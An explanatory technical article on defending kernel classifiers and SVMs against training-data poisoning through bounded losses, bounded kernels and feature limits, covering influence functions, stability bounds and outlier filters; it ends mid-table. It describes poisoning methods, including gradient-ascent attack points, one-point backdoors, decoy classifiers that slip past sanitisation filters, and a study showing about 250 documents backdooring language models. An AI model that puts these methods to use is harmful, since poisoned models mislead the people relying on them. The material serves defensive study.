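# Bounded losses, bounded kernels and bounded features as defences against data poisoning

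## What is data poisoning, and what does it mean for a training point to have influence?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model makes errors. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker disguises the inputs that an already trained model classifies. Poisoning is possible whenever training data comes from untrusted sources. For example, spam filters learn from mail that spammers wrote, and malware detectors learn from files that malware authors can submit. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that derives signatures for computer worms. Soon afterwards, others wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail too.

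The same problem now concerns the makers of large models, who collect much of their data from the open web. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier work which reported that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the dataset pointed to. That share may be enough for a successful attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

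Many defences try to find and delete the poisoned points. Another approach is to assume that some will remain and change the learner instead. The designer chooses the loss function, the kernel or the range of the input features so that no single training point, however extreme, can change the learned function much. One formula shows why these three choices matter, but stating it requires a few definitions.

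### What the attacker may do

Suppose an attacker controls m of the n points in a training set. The contamination fraction is ε = m/n. The attacker may add new points, replace existing ones, or flip labels, which means changing a point's label but not its input. Arbitrary replacement is the most general of these powers, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats label flipping as a special case of it. Clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters inputs but cannot choose their labels, are another special case. They matter in practice because many systems get their labels from someone other than the attacker. For example, a spammer can send any message, but the recipient decides whether to mark it as spam.

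Attackers also have different goals. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls an availability attack, aims to raise the model's overall error. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on chosen inputs. A backdoor attack poisons the model so that it behaves normally except on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Indiscriminate damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST points out, but a backdoored model can still score well on them.

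Theoretical work tends to assume an attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm. Few real attackers know that much, but a guarantee against a fully informed attacker also holds against anyone who knows less. An attacker without the real data can also often collect similar data and practise the attack on it.

### The learned function as a sum of pushes

Take a problem with two classes. Each training point is an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, either +1 or −1. The learner looks for a function f whose sign gives the predicted class. The product y·f(x) is the *margin*: it is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the prediction is right by a wide distance. A *loss function* ℓ turns each prediction into a cost, and training means finding the f that minimises

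(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖².

The sum on the left is the average loss. The term on the right penalises functions that vary steeply, and the regularisation strength λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The *support vector machine* (SVM) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). This loss is zero when the margin y·f(x) is at least 1, and it grows linearly without bound as the margin falls below 1.

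In the simplest case f is linear, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a list of weights and ‖f‖ is the length of w. To get curved boundaries, one maps each input x to a vector Φ(x) in a larger space, called the feature space, and looks for a linear function there, so that f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩. The learner never has to write Φ(x) down, because it needs only the inner products k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. The function k that computes them is called the *kernel*. The linear kernel is the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩, for which Φ(x) is x itself. The RBF or Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), measures how close two inputs are and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length of Φ(x) is √k(x, x), which is 1 for every input under the RBF kernel. Under the linear kernel it is the length of x, which can be arbitrarily large.

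Now suppose that training has found its minimum, and nudge f by a small function g. The prediction at xᵢ changes by ⟨g, Φ(xᵢ)⟩. Write sᵢ for the slope of the loss at point i, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as the prediction f(xᵢ) increases. Then the loss at that point changes by sᵢ⟨g, Φ(xᵢ)⟩, while the penalty changes by 2λ⟨f, g⟩. At a minimum these changes must cancel for every possible g, so

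(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ Φ(xᵢ) + 2λf = 0,

and therefore

**f = −(1/(2λn)) Σᵢ sᵢ Φ(xᵢ).**

The learned function is a sum of pushes, one from each training point. Each push points along Φ(xᵢ), and its strength is the slope sᵢ of the loss at that point divided by 2λn. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, give the formula for convex losses, including those with corners, where sᵢ is replaced by some value between the slopes on either side. The derivation does not need convexity, because it uses only the fact that first-order changes in the loss and the penalty cancel at the solution. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove the same decomposition for the last layer of a neural network at any stationary point, even one that is not the global minimum.

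For the SVM, the formula uses the hinge loss, whose slope is −y where the margin is below 1 and zero where it is above. A point with a margin above 1 therefore contributes nothing, while a point with a margin below 1 contributes yᵢΦ(xᵢ) times 1/(2λn), the maximum weight, which most SVM texts call C. A badly misclassified point has the same weight as a slightly misclassified one. With the squared loss (y − f(x))², the slope grows in proportion to the error, so an extreme enough label can make a point's contribution arbitrarily large.

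The length of a single push is |sᵢ|·√k(xᵢ, xᵢ)/(2λn). A designer can limit it by choosing a loss with a bounded slope or a kernel that keeps Φ(x) short. With a linear kernel, where Φ(x) grows with x, the designer can limit the raw features instead, for example by clipping every value to a fixed range. If the slope never exceeds L and the length of Φ(x) never exceeds κ, no push can be longer than Lκ/(2λn). Raising λ also lowers this bound, but for clean points as much as for poisoned ones.

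### From pushes to influence

A point's push is only part of its effect. When an attacker inserts a point, the function shifts, which changes the predictions at all the other points and the slope of the loss at each. Some honest points then push harder and others stop pushing. A measure of influence should include these changes as well.

Statisticians had such a measure long before anyone worried about poisoning. The *influence function* is the rate at which the result of an estimation changes when an infinitesimal share of the data moves to one chosen point. Let P be the distribution of the data, T(P) the result of training on it, and δ_z the distribution that puts all its weight on the single point z = (x, y). Then

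IF(z) = lim (ε → 0) of [T((1 − ε)P + ε·δ_z) − T(P)] / ε.

The mean is the simplest example. If the data have mean μ, mixing in a share ε at the value z changes the mean to (1 − ε)μ + εz, and the influence of z is z − μ. This influence has no limit, so a single extreme value can move the mean by any amount. The median changes far less, because a value a million units away counts only as one more value on that side.

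For a real training set, Christmann and Steinwart also use a finite version of the influence function, the sensitivity curve, which is n times the change in the learned function when one point z joins the other n − 1. They prove, for smooth convex losses and bounded kernels, that the influence function depends on z only through the slope of the loss at z and a transformed copy of Φ(x), the same two ingredients as in the push. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) had earlier given bounds of this kind for classifiers. The influence function concerns a vanishing share of the data, so a bounded influence function alone does not determine how much harm an attacker with 5% of the training set can do.

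### The attack on the SVM

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) measured experimentally how much one training point can affect an SVM. The paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award in 2022, and the award committee considered it among the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning (AIhub, *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced*, 2022).

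The attacker copies a point from one class and gives it the other class's label. At each step, the attacker calculates how a small move of this point would change the SVM's hinge loss on a separate validation set, moves the point a short distance in the direction that raises this loss fastest, and retrains the SVM. The attack ends when the loss stops rising. This procedure is gradient ascent. It works like the gradient descent usually used to train models, except that it raises the loss instead of lowering it and adjusts the position of one training point instead of the model's parameters.

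The gradient is hard to compute because moving the attack point changes the trained SVM, and no simple formula gives the new one. Biggio and colleagues use the conditions that hold at the SVM's optimum. As long as each training point stays correctly classified beyond the margin, exactly on it, or in violation of it, a small move changes the solution smoothly, and a system of linear equations gives the change. The resulting gradient has a direct part, from the altered kernel values between the attack point and the validation points, and an indirect part, from the adjustment of the points on the margin. Both parts are multiplied by the attack point's own weight in the SVM's decision function. If the attack point ends up correctly classified beyond the margin, that weight drops to zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

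They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using linear SVMs trained on only 100 digits each to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs the paper shows, a single attack point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error from the initial label flip alone. The finished attack images look like blends of the two digits. For instance, the lower stroke of the 7 straightens to resemble a 1.

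However, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) explains that each displayed result was a favourable run, the best of five restarts. In averages over randomly drawn training sets, without restarts, the attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%. That is still a small share, but it is several points in a hundred rather than one. The attacker also knew the training data and chose the labels freely. The training set was tiny too, with only 100 points, and at the same λ a set of 10,000 would cut the cap on each push by a factor of a hundred.

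A smaller experiment in the 2012 paper bears more directly on the choice of kernel. It used two clouds of points in the plane, with 25 training points in each, and an attack point that could start in one cloud and move from there. With the linear kernel, the attack point moved outwards until it reached the corner of the square that the experimenters had drawn around the data. Biggio and colleagues describe the error surface in this case as unbounded. The penalty does limit the damage somewhat, since λ‖f‖² at the optimum cannot exceed 1, the average hinge loss of the function that is zero everywhere, but there is no natural limit to how far out the attacker can move the point and still increase the error. With the RBF kernel, the attack point stopped at a maximum inside the region. The difference follows from the formula. Under the linear kernel Φ(x) is x, so a distant point can have a large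 influence. Under the RBF kernel Φ(x) always has length 1, and a point far from all the others has a kernel value near zero with each of them, so it hardly changes the predictions that matter. The attacker therefore does best by placing the point near the data. The digit experiments used only the linear kernel, so they do not show how much protection the RBF kernel would have given there.

Neither kernel changes the other factor in the push, which is the point's weight. Under the hinge loss, an attack point deep in the wrong class keeps its full weight C, however absurd its label is. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues therefore suggested testing the attack against bounded losses, whose value never exceeds a fixed ceiling, and gave the ramp loss as an example. The ramp loss, min(1, hinge), is the hinge loss capped at 1. Once a point lies on the wrong side of the boundary, its ramp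 loss is at the cap and the slope is zero, so the point drops out of the sum. Other bounded losses level off more gradually.

Biggio and colleagues did not test bounded losses themselves, but they expected a trade-off between security and computation, in which the learner might resist poisoning better but would be harder to train. A loss that is bounded above cannot be convex unless it is constant, so training may have many local minima instead of the single optimum that makes an SVM easy to fit. The attack point stops influencing the solution only when the solution already fits that point badly, and training is not guaranteed to reach such a solution.

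## What does a bounded kernel guarantee?

With a convex loss such as the hinge loss, training has a single optimum. If the slope of the loss never exceeds L and the kernel is bounded, there is a provable limit on how far an attacker can move that optimum. A kernel is bounded if the length of Φ(x) never exceeds a constant κ. For the RBF kernel, κ = 1.

### The influence of one point

Let f_P be the function that training produces from the data distribution P, and let s(x, y) be the slope of the loss at the point (x, y) when the prediction is f_P(x). For convex losses whose slope changes smoothly, Christmann and Steinwart proved in 2007 that an attack point z = (x, y) has the influence function

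**IF(z) = H⁻¹E[s(X, Y)Φ(X)] − s(x, y)·H⁻¹Φ(x).**

Here E is the average over P, and H is the Hessian of the training objective, which measures how sharply the objective curves upwards in each direction from its minimum.

The attack point does not appear in the first term. That term comes from the honest data, which lose a little weight when the attack point gains some, and it is the same wherever the attacker puts the point. The attacker controls only the second term, through the slope s(x, y) and through Φ(x). The factor H⁻¹ accounts for the way the honest data readjust. Along a direction u of length 1 in feature space, the objective curves upwards at the rate

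2λ + E[c(X, Y)·⟨u, Φ(X)⟩²],

where c is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. If many honest points lie along u, the average is large and the attack point achieves little in that direction. If hardly any do, only the penalty's 2λ holds the function in place.

A convex loss never has negative curvature, so the rate is at least 2λ in every direction, and H⁻¹ stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/(2λ). The attacker's term therefore has length at most Lκ/(2λ).

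With an RBF kernel, only the slope of the loss could make the influence grow without limit. For regression, where y can be any real number, Christmann and Steinwart conclude that the influence function is bounded exactly when the loss has a bounded slope. The squared loss has slope −2(y − f(x)), which is unbounded in y. Its curvature is 2 everywhere, so H stays the same whatever response the attacker chooses. The fitted function is linear in the responses, so raising one response by 1,000 shifts a prediction a thousand times as far as raising it by 1. The bounded kernel cannot prevent this because it limits only the effect of x.

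In classification y is always +1 or −1, so the attacker can't choose an extreme response. The penalty also limits the predictions. As with the hinge loss, λ‖f‖² is at most 1 for the squared loss and for exp(−y·f(x)), the loss behind AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. No prediction can then exceed κ/√λ in size, which bounds the slope even for these two losses. Christmann and Steinwart covered both in their 2004 paper, alongside the SVM and kernel logistic regression. A bounded influence can still be large, though. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, predictions stay below 3.2, and the slope can reach 8.3 for the squared loss and 23.6 for the exponential loss, compared with 1 for the hinge loss.

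### Losses with corners

The 2007 formula does not cover losses with corners, such as the usual loss for support vector regression, max(|y − f(x)| − τ, 0). This loss ignores errors up to a tolerance τ and grows linearly beyond it. Most texts write the tolerance as ε and call this the ε-insensitive loss. Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, extended the result using a kind of derivative that allows a different slope on each side of a corner. Their influence function has the same form as before, and they showed that it is bounded for the insensitive loss, for Huber's loss (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) and for the pinball loss, which estimates quantiles by penalizing overestimates and underestimates at different rates. When the share of bad data is small, an attacker who doubles it shifts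 the function about twice as far.

The extension holds only under demanding conditions. For Huber's loss with an RBF kernel, the theorem requires λ to be above 1/2, which is heavy regularisation. For the insensitive and pinball losses, λ can be any positive number, but the probability that a response falls in a short interval near the fitted curve must shrink faster than the interval's length. Responses with an ordinary continuous density near the curve violate this condition. Christmann and Van Messem show with a counterexample that their technique needs some assumption of this kind. However, these conditions come from the method of proof. A second result, which limits the effect of any finite share of poisoned data, requires no smoothness.

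### A bound for any share of poisoned data

Suppose the attacker replaces a share ε of the training set, changing the distribution from P to Q. The aim is to limit the distance between f_P, the function learned from the clean data, and f_Q, the function learned from the poisoned data.

A convex function lies above its tangents, so at every point

ℓ(y, f_Q(x)) ≥ ℓ(y, f_P(x)) + s(x, y)·(f_Q(x) − f_P(x)).

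The penalty obeys an exact identity:

λ‖f_Q‖² = λ‖f_P‖² + 2λ⟨f_P, f_Q − f_P⟩ + λ‖f_Q − f_P‖².

Average the first line over the poisoned data and add the second. The left side is now the poisoned training objective at f_Q, which cannot exceed its value at f_P, because f_Q is the minimiser. The sum-of-pushes formula gives 2λf_P = −E_P[sΦ], and after substituting this one is left with

λ‖f_Q − f_P‖² ≤ ⟨f_P − f_Q, E_Q[sΦ] − E_P[sΦ]⟩.

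An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. Dividing by λ‖f_Q − f_P‖ therefore gives

‖f_Q − f_P‖ ≤ (1/λ)·‖E_Q[sΦ] − E_P[sΦ]‖.

The two averages differ only in the share ε that the attacker replaced. For removed and inserted points alike, sΦ is never longer than Lκ. Hence

**‖f_Q − f_P‖ ≤ 2εκL/λ.**

A prediction is the inner product of f with Φ(x), so no single prediction can move by more than κ times this amount, 2εκ²L/λ.

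This argument uses only slopes at the clean solution, so it doesn't need to track how retraining affects each honest point. Christmann and Steinwart state the bound for regression losses that depend on y − f(x), but the proof uses only convexity and the limit on the slope, so it also works for the hinge loss. The bound holds even if the attacker knows everything and can choose any inputs and labels.

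The bound also holds whether one starts from the clean or the poisoned model, so a defender who has only the poisoned model can use it. If the attacker controls at most a share ε of the training data and the model's prediction at x exceeds 2εκ²L/λ in absolute value, then training on the clean data would have put x in the same class.

### The role of regularisation

With n = 1,000 training points, κ = L = 1 and λ = 0.1, one attack point can move a prediction by at most 0.02. Fifty attack points can move it by at most 1, a full margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to where the hinge loss reaches zero. With the same kernel and loss but λ = 0.001, the bound for a single point is 2, which is too loose to be useful because it allows a prediction to change from +1 to −1. The guarantee therefore depends on the regularisation as well as the kernel, and a bounded kernel with very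 weak regularisation guarantees almost nothing.

The bound also limits honest points, which reduces accuracy. At λ = 0.1, no training point can add more than 1/(2λn) = 0.005 to a prediction, so a prediction of 1 needs at least 200 points. Thirty samples of a rare type of malware that resembles nothing else in the data can therefore contribute at most 0.15 together, the same limit that applies to thirty attack points. At λ = 0.001, two points are enough for a prediction of 1.

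The learned function also cannot change quickly between nearby inputs. At λ = 0.1, the norm ‖f‖ of an SVM is at most 3.2, so f can rise from −1 to +1 between two inputs only if their similarity under the RBF kernel is at most 0.8. If two inputs from different classes are more similar than this, the SVM cannot classify both correctly with a full margin. At λ = 0.001, the similarity limit is 0.998, which hardly constrains the fit.

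For an SVM classifier, extra regularisation eventually stops helping. Once λ exceeds 1/2, with κ = 1, every prediction has absolute value below 1, so every training point violates the margin and receives the maximum weight. The SVM then becomes a vote in which each training point counts according to its similarity to x. Raising λ further shrinks all predictions by the same factor, so the predicted classes and the attacker's share of the vote don't change.

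The robustness guarantee also conflicts with consistency in the large-sample theory. A learner is consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows. The consistency theorem in Christmann and Steinwart's 2007 paper lets λ shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that, for losses that grow linearly, λ²n still tends to infinity. The choice λ = n^(−1/4) meets this condition, and it falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as n grows from 10,000 to 100 million. The bound for one attack point then falls from 0.002 to 0.000002. But the bound for 1% of the data rises from 0.2 to 2, so the guarantee against a fixed share of poisoned data weakens as the training set grows.

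Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, proved that small errors in many data points, or large errors in a few, have only a slight effect on the result at every sample size, provided that the regularisation parameter λ is fixed, the kernel is bounded and continuous, and the loss is convex with bounded slope. This property fails under very mild conditions when λ shrinks to zero, yet every proof of universal consistency they knew of lets λ do so. In the SVM example in *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation* (2024), λ decreases to a positive limit instead.

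People often choose λ and the kernel width by trying several values on the data, which the attacker may have poisoned. Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, showed that slight simultaneous changes in the data, λ and the kernel change the predictions only slightly. Their theorem takes the change in λ as given, so it does not limit how far poisoned data could shift the choice of λ.

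### Uniform stability

Learning theorists had already found a very similar inequality while studying a different problem. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, wanted to know when a low training error implies a low error on new data. They say that a learner has uniform stability β if removing any one point from any training set changes the loss on any test point by at most β. For regularised kernel methods with a convex loss they proved

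β ≤ L²κ²/(2λn),

which is 0.005 in the example with λ = 0.1.

This definition takes the worst case over training sets and test points, so the result also holds against an attacker who chooses both. Weaker notions of stability average over random data, so they don't give this guarantee. For example, the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an input by a vote among its k closest training points, is stable on average because a random training point is seldom among the k closest to a random input. But an attacker can place a training point among the k closest to a chosen input and change the result of a narrow vote.

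The proof also gives a better constant than the 2007 bound. Removing one point moves f by at most κL/(2λn), so replacing one, which means removing a point and adding another, moves f by at most κL/(λn). Replacing a share ε of the points one at a time therefore moves f by at most **εκL/λ**, half the earlier figure. In the example with λ = 0.1, an attacker would need at least 100 points instead of 50 to move a prediction by a full margin. The constant can't be improved further in general, because when λ exceeds 1/2 and the SVM acts as a simple vote, flipping the labels of a share ε of the data, all located at x and in one class, moves the prediction at x by exactly ε/λ.

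Bousquet and Elisseeff's analysis also covers the squared loss, but only for responses in the range [0, B], and the bound grows with B². They add that a stable learner must allow a significant number of training errors, since one that only minimises the training error cannot be stable in their sense. Ordinary SVM software usually adds a constant offset b to f and does not penalise it, but Bousquet and Elisseeff analysed SVMs without the offset and left open whether their results extend to it.

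### Outlying responses and outlying inputs

Christmann and Steinwart illustrated their 2007 theorems with small simulations. They took 101 evenly spaced values of x from −5 to 5 and set each response to x plus random noise with variance 1. With an RBF kernel and λ = 0.05, the squared loss and the insensitive loss gave almost the same curve on these data.

They then moved one data point to (−2, 100), far above all the others. The curve fitted with the squared loss changed much more than the one fitted with the insensitive loss. The bound explains why the second curve changed little. With n = 101 and λ = 0.05, replacing one point cannot move any prediction by more than 0.2 under the sharper constant, however large the new response is.

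In their next simulation, Christmann and Steinwart kept the insensitive loss and added one, two and then three copies of the point (100, 0) to the original data. This is a leverage point, meaning its input lies far enough from the rest to strongly affect a linear model. The fit depended heavily on the number of copies with the linear kernel, but the predictions remained stable with the RBF kernel. Under the linear kernel, Φ(x) is twenty times as long at x = 100 as at x = 5, the edge of the original data. Under the RBF kernel with γ = 0.1, the similarity between these two inputs is exp(−902.5), which is effectively zero. The added points can therefore change the curve near x = 100 but have practically no direct effect on it between −5 and 5. Christmann and Van Messem likewise expect the influence of bad data under an RBF kernel to be roughly local.

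Locality also creates a weakness. In the last simulation, Christmann and Steinwart added two contradictory points: (100, 0), which is far from the line that generated the data, and (100, 100), which is on it. No function can fit both, and there are no clean points nearby to show which is right. Two RBF models with different settings produced different curves. Christmann and Steinwart warn that predictions cannot in general be expected to be robust where the training set has few or no points, because a single added point can have a big impact there if the kernel allows a rich enough set of functions. They chose the settings to make this visible and did not tune them on data. One of the two models had λ = 0.00005, at which the bound for a single point is in the hundreds.

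A larger λ reduces the effect of such a point, but that may not help in classification. Far from all clean data, an RBF model without an offset predicts values close to zero, so a shift of 0.005 can determine the predicted class.

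## Does it help to bound the feature values themselves?

With a linear kernel, κ is the length of the longest permitted input, so the earlier guarantees apply only if the designer limits the length of the inputs.

### Capping, boxes and unit length

Capping, also called clipping, replaces any feature value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. A box constraint instead rejects any input with a value outside its range. In both cases, if each of d features lies between −c and c, the maximum input length, κ, is c√d. Normalisation divides every input by its own length, so κ = 1 however many features there are.

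Limiting each feature to a fixed range gives a weaker guarantee as the number of features grows. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, so an all-white image has length √784 = 28. The bound on the change in a prediction grows with κ², so at the same λ it is up to 784 times looser for a linear kernel on raw pixels than for an RBF kernel. With 1,000 training points and λ = 0.1, replacing one point moves a prediction by at most 0.01 under the RBF kernel, using the sharper constant. For the linear kernel on raw pixels, the limit is 7.84, which guarantees very little. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel helps somewhat, because it halves the maximum length to 14.

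Dividing every pixel by 28 would also bring κ down to 1, but it would have the same effect as multiplying λ by 784. The classifier would need weights 28 times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty grows with the square of the weights. An attacker's advantage depends on how much longer an attack point can be than the honest points. Most of a digit image is black background, so real digits are much shorter than 28, and a nearly white image can move the weights further than any honest point. Normalisation removes this advantage because it gives every input the same length.

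Both methods lose information. After capping, the learner cannot distinguish values beyond the cap. After normalisation, an email and the same email pasted ten times have identical word-count features.

The designer also has to choose ranges that the attacker can't influence. Designers often rescale a feature using its smallest and largest values in the training set. If a feature normally runs from 0 to 1, a single attack point with the value 1,000 squeezes all the clean values into the bottom thousandth of the range. Dividing each input by its own length avoids this problem.

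### What one long point can do

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) show in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, without limits on feature values, a single poisoned point can plant a backdoor. Suppose the clean inputs are all zero along some direction, such as a pixel that is always black. The attacker adds one point of length r in that direction, with the label +1. Because the clean points have no component in this direction, the classifier's weight there depends only on the attack point and the penalty. If r exceeds 1/√C, where C = 1/(2λn) is the maximum weight of a point, the SVM classifies the attack point with a full margin. Its predictions on clean inputs do not change. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the attack point to any input.

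With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, the required length is √(2λn), or about 14.1. The SVM's prediction for a point of length 1 is only 0.005. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker needs more than 200 pixels that are always black. Applying the same limits at prediction time also prevents the trigger from being stronger than the attack point, so it raises a prediction by at most 1 and fails on any input whose clean prediction is below −1.

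An attacker who knows of no unused direction can use a random one, but the theory then requires a longer point. In experiments on standard image, text and tabular datasets, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success with points much shorter than the theory requires. They did not study whether an outlier filter would remove such points.

### Filters that take their limits from the data

An outlier filter also limits the inputs, but it derives the limits from the training data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two such rules for linear SVMs. Let μ_y be the centre of class y, meaning the average of all inputs with that label. The *sphere* rule deletes points that are too far from the centre of their class. The *slab* rule measures distance only along the line between the two centres. A point with label y survives both if

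‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y,

where the designer chooses the limits r_y and s_y. The sphere bounds κ, since no surviving input can be longer than ‖μ_y‖ + r_y. The slab adds a limit in the direction that separates the class centres.

Steinhardt and colleagues also showed how to calculate an upper bound on the damage from all permitted attack points together. Suppose the attacker adds ε attack points for every clean point. (Measured this way, 30% poison makes up 23% of the combined training set.) Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total cannot exceed that of any other model θ. The loss on attack points is never negative, so the loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed the total either. Hence, for every θ,

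**clean loss after poisoning ≤ clean loss of θ + ε · (largest loss of θ on any permitted point).**

Here the designer regularises by limiting the length of the weight vector, so no penalty term appears. The right-hand side does not depend on which points the attacker chose, so an algorithm can search for the θ that minimises it by repeatedly finding the permitted point with the highest loss and adjusting θ to reduce that loss. The points it finds also form an attack. For convex losses and large datasets, the total training loss under this attack comes close to the upper bound.

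This result applies to test error only if the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data and the filter does not delete clean points that matter much to the model. The calculation also needs the clean data, so a designer can use it to test a defence on a known dataset, but not to certify a model trained on data that may already be poisoned.

The filter worked well when it knew the true class centres. Steinhardt and colleagues tested it on MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 training images of ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 images of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 neural-network features. With 30% poison, the upper bounds on test error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%.

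In practice, the defender must estimate the centres from data that may include the attack points. With at most 5% poison, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish both remained safe. With 30%, an attacker who could shift the centres raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, far above the 7% bound for known centres. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22%.

A sphere of fixed radius around a class's centre admits more distant attack points as the amount of poison grows. Suppose attack points make up a share a of their class and all lie at distance D from its clean centre. They pull the centre towards them by aD, which leaves them (1 − a)D from the new centre. A sphere of radius r then admits them up to a distance of r/(1 − a) from the clean centre. If the two clean classes are the same size and all the poison goes into one of them, poison equal to 3% of the clean data extends the attacker's reach by 6%,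 and 30% extends it by 60%.

The slab is easier to manipulate, because moving one class centre also turns the line between the two class centres. In the attack on MNIST-1-7, nearly all the attack points sat in one place and turned the slab so far that it admitted points well beyond the centre of the opposite class. A defender with even a small trusted dataset would therefore do better to calculate the centres from that data.

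These certificates assume the attacker chooses all the points before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) covers models that keep learning from new data, where an attacker can watch the model and adapt. The researchers also confine attack points to a permitted set, which can represent normalisation or an outlier filter, and calculate an upper bound on the model's long-run average loss. So far they have made this calculation practical for mean estimation and linear classifiers.

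### Many features leave more room for attack

Knowing the true centres did not protect every dataset. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews with a feature for each of 89,527 words, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison. They attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart.

As an idealised example, suppose the d features are independent and each has standard deviation σ. A typical honest point then lies about σ√d from its class centre, so the sphere must have at least that radius to keep most of the honest data. The honest point's distance comes from small deviations in many directions, but an attacker can place a point at the full distance along one chosen direction. That distance is 28 standard deviations with 784 features and 299 with 89,527 features.

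*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) found a similar effect in linear classifiers built on random features of MNIST and FashionMNIST images. Models with many features did very poorly at poisoning rates of 1% or less, even though the training procedure trimmed extreme gradients. The attacker in these experiments manipulated gradients directly instead of submitting data points.

### Attacks from inside the permitted region

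In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five filters. Two were the sphere and the slab. The other three remove, respectively, points with a high loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points outside the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter deleted 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most 3% poison. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

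With 3% poison and whichever filter worked best against the attack, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset, from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, but hardly changed on MNIST-1-7. The datasets also had different feature limits. Pixels had to lie between 0 and 1, word counts only had to be non-negative whole numbers, and the Dogfish features had no limits.

The attacker concentrated the poison in very few places. Koh and colleagues proved that, if the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex, an attacker of a linear SVM needs only two distinct points, one per class, each copied as many times as necessary. Attack points that violate the margin all have the same weight, so replacing those in one class with copies of their average leaves the sum of pushes unchanged. The average also violates the margin, and it is still permitted because the region is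 convex. Concentrating the poison therefore does not weaken the attack, and it gets past the nearest-neighbour filter because each copy has other copies right beside it.

To get past the filter that removes high-loss points, the attacker first chooses a decoy classifier with a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. The attacker then looks for points that the decoy fits well and that will make training produce a similar classifier. After training, the attack points have a low loss, so the filter is unlikely to remove them.

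The sphere was essential because without it an attack point could lie arbitrarily far away. The slab lowered the error by a few percentage points. The filters based on nearest neighbours and on the main directions of variation added almost nothing.

Stronger regularisation did not reliably help either. Koh and colleagues took attacks on Enron designed for one value of λ and trained SVMs on the same poisoned data, with λ ranging from a tenth of that value to ten times it. Under the sphere filter, test error generally rose with λ. This is compatible with the earlier bound, which limits how far predictions move, not how many change sign. A larger λ also shrinks correct predictions towards zero and makes it harder for the model to fit the clean and poisoned points together.

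### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, explain much of the difference between datasets with three quantities. They measure each along the weight vector of the classifier trained on clean data:

- *Separation* is the distance between the averages of the two classes.
- *Spread* is the standard deviation within the classes.
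- *Region size* is the distance between the two most extreme permitted points.

Their upper bound comes from setting θ to the clean classifier in the inequality behind the sphere and slab certificate. For the hinge loss, the error after poisoning is at most the clean classifier's loss plus ε(1 + region size). The clean loss is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and a small region limits the second term.

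They then ran the best available attacks on linear SVMs with 3% poison and no filter:

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
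| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
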